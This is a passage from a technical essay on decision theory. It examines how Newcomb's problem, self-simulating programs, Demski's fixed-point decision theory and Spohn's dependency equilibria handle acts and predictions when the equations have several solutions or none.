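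We could try to avoid a sudden change by using degrees of dependence. For an agent with the constant 1 program, let w be the probability that the simulation's output would change if the agent's did. Taking one box pays $1,000,000. Taking both has an expected payoff of $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × w, so taking one is better if w is above 0.001. The expected payoff from taking both changes gradually with w, but we don't know how to measure w. The predictor's accuracy doesn't determine it, because a table of stored answers can be perfectly accurate even though its output wouldn't change if the agent's did.

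The same story can support more than one graph. In a problem by the philosopher Andy Egan, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but you are confident that only a psychopath would press it. Soares and Levinstein treat being a psychopath as depending on what your algorithm would do in various circumstances. Setting the algorithm to press the button then makes you a psychopath, so you refrain. They note that we could instead treat psychopathy as a condition that influences what you do but doesn't depend on your algorithm. In that case, setting the algorithm doesn't change whether you are a psychopath.

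### When the output is also an input

If a program reads a simulation of itself, its output is C = g(P) and its input is P = C. Setting C to 1 deletes the equation C = g(P) but keeps P = C, so the input also becomes 1. The contrary program then reads a prediction of 1 and outputs 1, although its code specifies an output of 0 for that input. We can't always avoid this by leaving the input as it was, because the contrary program has no consistent input to keep and the copying program has two. Treating the input as separate from the output restores the cycle between M and P.

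Yudkowsky and Soares describe a different kind of self-reference in their theory. The agent's model contains a variable for the agent's own output, and the variable's name refers to the model. They consider this harmless because the agent can use the name without knowing the variable's value, and Kleene's theorem shows how to construct such a reference. But a self-simulating program needs its output's value before it can produce that output.

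We might try to respect the program's code on other inputs by setting its output only for the input it has received. Functional decision theory does something similar when an agent makes an observation, because it sets the variable for the function's output on that observation. Suppose the agent sees a full box, so it sets g(1) and leaves g(0) unchanged. If we keep the requirement that P = A, the results depend on g(0):

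| Program | Set g(1) = 1 | Set g(1) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 or contrary, with g(0) = 1 | one solution: $1,000,000 | no solution |
| Constant 0 or copying, with g(0) = 0 | two solutions: $1,000,000 or $1,000 | one solution: $1,000 |

So for every program, exactly one of the two choices has a unique solution. Drescher's rule, P = g(1), avoids this because it doesn't involve g(0). But to evaluate taking both boxes on seeing a full one, we set g(1) to 0. The predictor then leaves the box empty, so the agent never sees a full box, and we judge the act by a situation in which the agent doesn't perform it. Schwarz finds this result odd in the blackmail case.

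If we give every level of self-simulation its own variable, we have to decide how many levels to set. For the contrary program, let A0 = 1 − A1, A1 = 1 − A2 and so on, with A1 as the prediction. Setting only A0 leaves two solutions, one where the prediction is 0 and one where it is 1. If we merge the levels below A0 into one variable, M, there is no solution. If we merge every level, including A0, and set them together, there is exactly one solution.

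### What would settle the question

We can't choose a surgery just because its equations always have a unique solution. Setting C assigns the contrary program a payoff of $1,000,000 for taking one box, even though no perfectly accurate predictor can show this program its prediction. Setting only A correctly leaves the model without a solution.

Observing the agent and the predictor without intervening can't distinguish the models with separate and shared variables either, because both have the same solutions before an intervention, whatever the program. An agent could try to avoid choosing between the models by conditioning on its act instead of setting it. For the copying program, conditioning on A = 1 gives $1,000,000 and conditioning on A = 0 gives $1,000, the same payoffs as setting C. MacDermott and colleagues think that conditioning on the agent's policy is probably an adequate substitute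 for functional decision theory, because agents can learn the necessary probabilities by observation. But conditioning still leaves the payoff undefined for an act that has probability zero.

Experiments can give either set of payoffs, depending on when we intervene. If we override an agent's output after the predictor has simulated it, the prediction stays the same, as when we set only A. If we install a constant program before the predictor copies the agent, the act and the prediction both change, as when we set C. Soares and Fallenstein make the same distinction for programmers whose agent will play the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. The programmers should make the agent defect if they can edit it alone after the copying, but cooperate if they are writing the program that both agents will run.

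An agent that can rewrite itself faces the same change. Soares and Fallenstein show that a causal decision theorist about to be copied would rewrite itself to cooperate, because both copies would inherit the new program. If it could first rewrite itself only after being copied, it would keep its program and defect, because it would treat the other copy's choice as independent of its own.

Much of the disagreement therefore disappears once we specify when the intervention happens and which machines it reaches. The remaining disagreement concerns an agent that deliberates after the copying, when nobody is changing any code. The experiments show what would happen if someone overrode the agent's act or had given it another program, but not which of these the agent should imagine when it compares its options. To set the computation in general, we would also need a rule for deciding whether other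 processes, such as similar programs and predictors that only read the code, change with the agent's output. Yudkowsky and Soares call learning these dependencies from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

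## What to do when several solutions or none remain

Even when we agree on which equations an intervention changes, an agent may still lack payoffs to compare. If we set only the copying program's act, each act leaves two solutions, and if we set only the contrary program's act, each leaves none. An agent in either position needs some further reason to prefer one act to another.

### Choosing between two solutions

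The copying program and its accurate predictor have the solutions (1, 1), which pays $1,000,000, and (0, 0), which pays $1,000. The accounts discussed so far suggest two ways of choosing between them, and a third is to choose the solution that pays more.

| Rule | Solution | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | each with probability ½ | $500,500 on average |
| Starting value | whichever value the process started from | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
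| Highest payoff | (1, 1) | $1,000,000 |

These rules are suited to different questions. The post-selection rule gives equal weights, which might suit an outsider who knows only the equations. If we know that the predictor works by repeated simulation and started from 0, we should expect the agent to get $1,000, however much it would prefer the million. Selecting by payoff makes sense only if the agent's preferences affect which solution comes about. The copying program's code contains no preferences, since it only reads P and outputs it. If anyone selects a solution here, it is the predictor, and a predictor who had to supply the million would have a good reason to select (0, 0).

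An agent that can choose its own program can avoid the question by choosing the one that always outputs 1. That program gets $1,000,000 under all three rules, and the copying program doesn't get more under any of them.

### Choosing the best self-fulfilling belief

The case for payoff selection is stronger when the prediction is the agent's own belief. *On decision-prediction fixed points* uses self-confidence as an example. People who think they are competent may work at improving and become competent, while people who think they are incompetent may not try. Either belief can be true of the person who holds it, so the paper concludes that the real decision is which belief to adopt.

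Abram Demski's post *FixDT* (2023) turns this idea into a decision theory. The name, which Scott Garrabrant coined, stands for "fixed-point decision theory". An ordinary agent starts with a probability distribution over what might happen. A FixDT agent starts with a function b, where b(p) is the distribution that would be right if the agent believed p. If the agent's beliefs had no influence on the world, b(p) would be the same for every p. The agent adopts a distribution p that meets two conditions:

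1. It does not refute itself, so b(p) = p.
2. Of the distributions that meet the first condition, it has the highest expected utility.

Acts then need no separate treatment. Suppose a robot's motor turns on whenever the robot assigns a probability above ¾ to the motor turning on. Believing that the motor will turn on makes it turn on, and believing that it won't keeps it off. The robot turns the motor on by adopting the first belief.

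For Newcomb's problem, suppose b takes any distribution over acts A and predictions P and rules out the cases where they differ. Every distribution in which A and P always match is then a fixed point. The best one assigns probability 1 to (1, 1), so the agent takes one box if its act follows its belief.

### Why the function has to be continuous

Demski suggests requiring b to be continuous, so that Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point if the set of distributions is also compact. A function that meets the conditions of Kakutani's theorem would also work. Requiring continuity seems arbitrary if b describes how the world responds to beliefs, because the world can respond abruptly. For example, if a sentence X is true exactly when the agent gives X a probability below ½, the actual response jumps from 1 to 0 at ½ and has no fixed point.

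Demski answers that b represents how the agent forms its beliefs, and that continuity reflects a limit on its self-knowledge. The agent can approximate the jump with a steep slope. If b falls linearly from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51, its fixed point is ½.

This guarantees that the agent can settle on a belief, but the belief may still be wrong. An agent that gives X a probability of exactly ½ makes X false, and one that gives it slightly less makes X true, so a probability near ½ is inaccurate in both cases.

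### Can an agent learn which beliefs are self-fulfilling?

The agent needs to know b to choose a good fixed point. Demski doubts that it could learn b from experience, because it observes only what happens after it adopts a belief, not what would have happened if it had adopted a different one.

For example, let p be the probability the agent assigns to taking one box, and suppose it takes one box if p is above ½ and both if p is below ½. The agent considers two hypotheses about b, the true one and a false one on which b(p) = p/2 for every p. If it gives the true hypothesis a weight of 0.2 and the false one 0.8, its combined function is 0.2 + 0.4p when p is above ½ and 0.4p when p is below ½. The only fixed point is 0, so the agent takes both boxes. Both hypotheses give this outcome probability 1, so the agent has no reason to change their weights and never learns that it would have taken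 one box if it had believed it would.

A commenter replied that the agent could try p = 1. The false hypothesis predicts a probability of ½, so it would lose weight when the agent took one box. But the agent's combined function maps 1 to 0.6, so p = 1 is inconsistent by the agent's own standards. Demski therefore objects that an agent can't explore this way without breaking the first condition.

The same commenter compared the problem to never finding out that an absurd stunt, such as a handstand with a burning banknote between one's toes, would create a utopia. Demski accepts the comparison if the agent would never try the stunt, and thinks such ignorance may be unavoidable. However, an ordinary agent can perform an act that it expects to go badly, whereas a FixDT agent must first believe that it will perform the act.

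A fixed point is easier to learn if it is attractive, meaning that a belief slightly off the fixed point produces an outcome closer to it. In the example, 0 and 1 are attractive. If the agent gave the two hypotheses equal weight, p = ⅔ would also be a fixed point of its combined function. The agent would then take one box every time, and the true hypothesis would gain weight. Near a repulsive fixed point, the outcome is further from the fixed point than the belief was, so experience counts against hypotheses that favor that point.

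Another comment on *FixDT* shows how an agent could learn what it controls. The agent watches two switches, each with two positions. Its beliefs influence one switch, and a fair coin flip sets the other, but the agent doesn't know which one it controls. If it believes that the switch it controls will be in a given position with probability x, the actual probability is ½ + ½∛(2x − 1). This is further from ½ than x is, unless x is 0, ½ or 1.

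By our calculation, an agent that thinks it is equally likely to control either switch can settle on a probability of about 0.68 that each switch is in the position it prefers. The switch it controls will then be in that position about 85% of the time and the other switch half the time, so the agent can soon tell which one it controls. If the cube root is replaced by a cube, the only fixed point is ½ for both switches, so the agent has no choice between solutions.

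The commenter sees nothing wrong with choosing only among attractive fixed points. Demski worries that these may be terrible while the repulsive ones are wonderful. In his example, a news network forecasts bank runs, choosing the accurate forecast that leads to the fewest runs. But about 5% more banks fail than it forecasts, so it keeps raising its forecasts, and more banks fail. The network could report 10% less than it expects, but viewers might notice and add the 10% back.

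*Agents as Webs of Beliefs* (2026) raises the different objection that an agent has to find all the fixed points to choose the best one, and that comparing them brings back difficulties like the five-and-ten problem. As an alternative, it proposes a slight pressure on beliefs towards good outcomes. Suppose your chance of winning a race is 36% if you train and 4% if you don't, and you think there is a 25% chance that you will train, so your overall chance of winning is 12%. Evidence fixes the 36% and the 4%, but the 25% is self-fulfilling. Pressure to raise your chance of winning can therefore raise your probability of training, possibly to nearly 100%.

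The post acknowledges that such an agent might get stuck. With a threshold of ½, an agent that is certain it will take both boxes returns to that certainty after a slight push towards taking one, because the outcome resets its probability of taking one box to 0. The agent's starting point then determines which solution it reaches, as it does with repeated simulation.

### Dependency equilibria

Two players can also have several consistent sets of beliefs about what they will do. In a Nash equilibrium, each player compares acts while holding the other's behaviour fixed. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) instead lets each player treat their own act as evidence about the other's.

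A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over pairs of acts, one for each player. For each player, any act with a positive probability must have at least as high an expected payoff, conditional on that act, as any other act. With the earlier payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, one such distribution is:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 0.375 | 0.125 |
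| Player defects | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Given that a player cooperates, the other cooperates with probability ¾, so the expected payoff is 1.5. Given that a player defects, the expected payoff is ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1, which is also 1.5. This is one of a continuous family of equilibria. If each player cooperates with probability x, both have an expected payoff of 1 + x, which ranges from 1 for mutual defection to 2 for mutual cooperation.

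At x = 1, defection has probability zero, so its conditional payoff is undefined. Spohn therefore uses distributions that approach certain cooperation but give every pair of acts a positive probability. Suppose both players defect with probability 0.01, and each of the two mismatched pairs has probability 0.0001. A player who defects then expects about 1.02, because the other nearly always defects too, while a player who cooperates expects about 2. As these probabilities shrink in the same way, the expected payoffs approach 1 for defecting and 2 for cooperating, so certain cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

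In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both dependency equilibria, the latter because every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. No dependency equilibrium in this game gives either player more than mutual cooperation does, so players who select the equilibrium with the highest payoff would both cooperate.

The game of matching pennies has stranger dependency equilibria. One player wins if two coins show the same side, and the other wins if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random. But in some dependency equilibria the coins always match, so the same player always wins. The other player loses with either side and so has no reason to prefer one, even though they would win if they turned their coin over after the first player had chosen.

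The selection problem also grows quickly with the number of players. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) notes that for typical payoffs the Nash equilibria are isolated points, while the dependency equilibria lie on a surface. The paper's formula gives this surface 1 dimension for two players with two acts each, 4 for three such players and 1,013 for ten. The paper studies a compromise in which a graph determines which players' acts may depend on each other.

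### Settling on the same solution

Spohn acknowledges that each player's act seems to depend on the other's, which would be a causal loop. He replies that the players' decisions may have a common cause, as in his reflexive graphs. The players can break this connection and defect, or maintain it and cooperate.

But the definition doesn't ensure that both players select the same equilibrium. If one selects mutual cooperation and the other selects mutual defection, the cooperator gets nothing. Selecting by payoff can even cause a mismatch. Suppose two people want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other prefers Stravinsky. If each selects their preferred equilibrium, they go to different concerts. If two drivers only want to use the same side of the road, both equilibria have the same payoff, so selecting by payoff doesn't determine which side to use.

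Identical programs can avoid this problem by applying the same deterministic rule to the same information, so that they select the same solution. However, as Spohn points out about a similar argument, their acts would match if both defected as well as if both cooperated, so we still need a theory that makes cooperation the rational choice.

Demski argues that if an agent believes another agent's probability of cooperating is tied to its own, it can select a fixed point where both cooperate, and the other agent will do the same if the belief is right. But he knows of no account of how agents would learn to cooperate this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that, under certain conditions, agents that predict themselves and each other come to act nearly optimally given their own beliefs, including their beliefs about how their actions are correlated.

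This result doesn't guarantee cooperation. Two agents who believe their choices are independent will both defect. Because they never observe cooperation, they may never find out that if one had cooperated, the other would have too.

### Three diagnoses when there is no solution

The equations for the contrary program and its accurate predictor have no solution, so we can't select one. We have to decide what is wrong with the description of the problem before we can rank the agent's acts.

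**The predictor cannot exist.** As we saw, no perfectly accurate predictor can show the contrary program its prediction. Vanessa Kosoy describes the same difficulty in an AXRP interview (2021). In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's dialogue *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an anonymous participant suspects that many problems with perfect predictors are inconsistent. If so, it wouldn't matter what a decision theory recommends in them, because they can't arise.

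On this diagnosis, we have to replace P = A with a description of what some real predictor does. If we then set only the act, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, whatever the prediction. If we set the program's output wherever it runs, we need to know how the real predictor's answer depends on that output.

**The program is defective.** The participant in the MIRI dialogue also discusses the traveller in Death in Damascus who tries to avoid Death and sets only the act. Either Death is a faulty predictor and sometimes fails to find the traveller, or the traveller is at fault, because they are always wrong about where they will go or fail to do what is best given their beliefs.

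If the problem lies with the contrary program, we can remove it from the options and rank the programs that remain. The constant 1 program gets the million without a rule for choosing between solutions, so this approach favours taking one box. The copying program allows both a good and a bad solution. The constant 1 program rules out only the bad one, while the contrary program rules out both.

It seems wrong to call the contrary program defective because it defeats a predictor. It follows its instructions correctly and always halts when it receives a prediction. In matching pennies, the player who wants the coins to differ would gladly run it.

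**The problem covers only some agents.** Newcomb's problem might have an unstated condition that the predictor works only on certain agents, such as those for whom some prediction would come true. The contrary program then doesn't face the problem, and we have no ranking of its acts. We can still compare agents who do face it by supposing, as Schwarz suggests, that you are the kind of agent who takes one box. That gives $1,000,000, while supposing that you are the kind who takes both gives $1,000.

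A problem by the philosopher Derek Parfit shows why this condition matters. You are dying in a desert, and a driver will take you to town only if you will pay $100 when you get there. If the driver predicts perfectly, someone who never pays never reaches town. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* points out that asking what such a person should do in town therefore leads to a contradiction, from which we can prove anything.

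A small chance of error removes the contradiction. Suppose the driver picks a random number from 1 to 10,000, always stops if it is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. People who never pay then sometimes reach town. If being rescued is worth $1,000,000 to you, a policy of paying is worth $999,900 and a policy of never paying is worth $100 on average.

The same change doesn't help with the contrary program. If Newcomb's predictor fills the box once in 10,000 times whatever the agent will do, the program has a definite payoff in that one case. In the other 9,999 cases, the prediction has to match the act, but the program makes either prediction false, so there is still no solution. The driver, by contrast, can leave a non-payer in the desert without making a false prediction.

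*Perfect Predictor* describes another repair, in which the predictor predicts how the agent would respond to an input that represents the situation, even if the situation is impossible. For transparent boxes, this amounts to Drescher's rule, P = g(1). This rule gives every program a payoff but no longer requires the prediction to match the act.

### Facts that would decide between the diagnoses

The equations A = 1 − P and P = A are compatible with all three diagnoses. To choose a diagnosis, we need to know how the predictor works, how long it has, and what it does if it can't find an answer. The table gives some possibilities.

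| What we learn | What happens to the contrary program | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor must fill the large box or leave it empty, and the agent sees which | The prediction is wrong, and the agent gets $1,001,000 or $0 | No such predictor can be perfect |
| The boxes are opaque, and the agent must calculate the prediction but has too little time | The agent gives its default answer, which the predictor can foresee | The program can't do what its author intended |
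| The predictor offers the boxes only to agents for whom some prediction would come true | The agent gets no offer | The problem covers only other agents |

In the first row, we can work out the payoff if we know the predictor's procedure, such as the depth and default answer of a simulation with a time limit. In the second row, the payoff depends on the agent's default instead. If the agent takes one box when it runs out of time, it gets $1,000,000, and if it takes both, it gets $1,000.

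A comment on *If you're in a situation, then it must be possible?* argues that perfect predictors pose no problem, because they are equivalent to the agent and are another place where it makes its choice. On this view, the difficult predictors are those too weak to simulate the agent. This seems right if the predictor and the agent have the same input, since setting the program's output then sets both the prediction and the choice. But with transparent boxes, extra computing power doesn't help the predictor, because the contrary program can infer the prediction from the contents of the large box and do the opposite.
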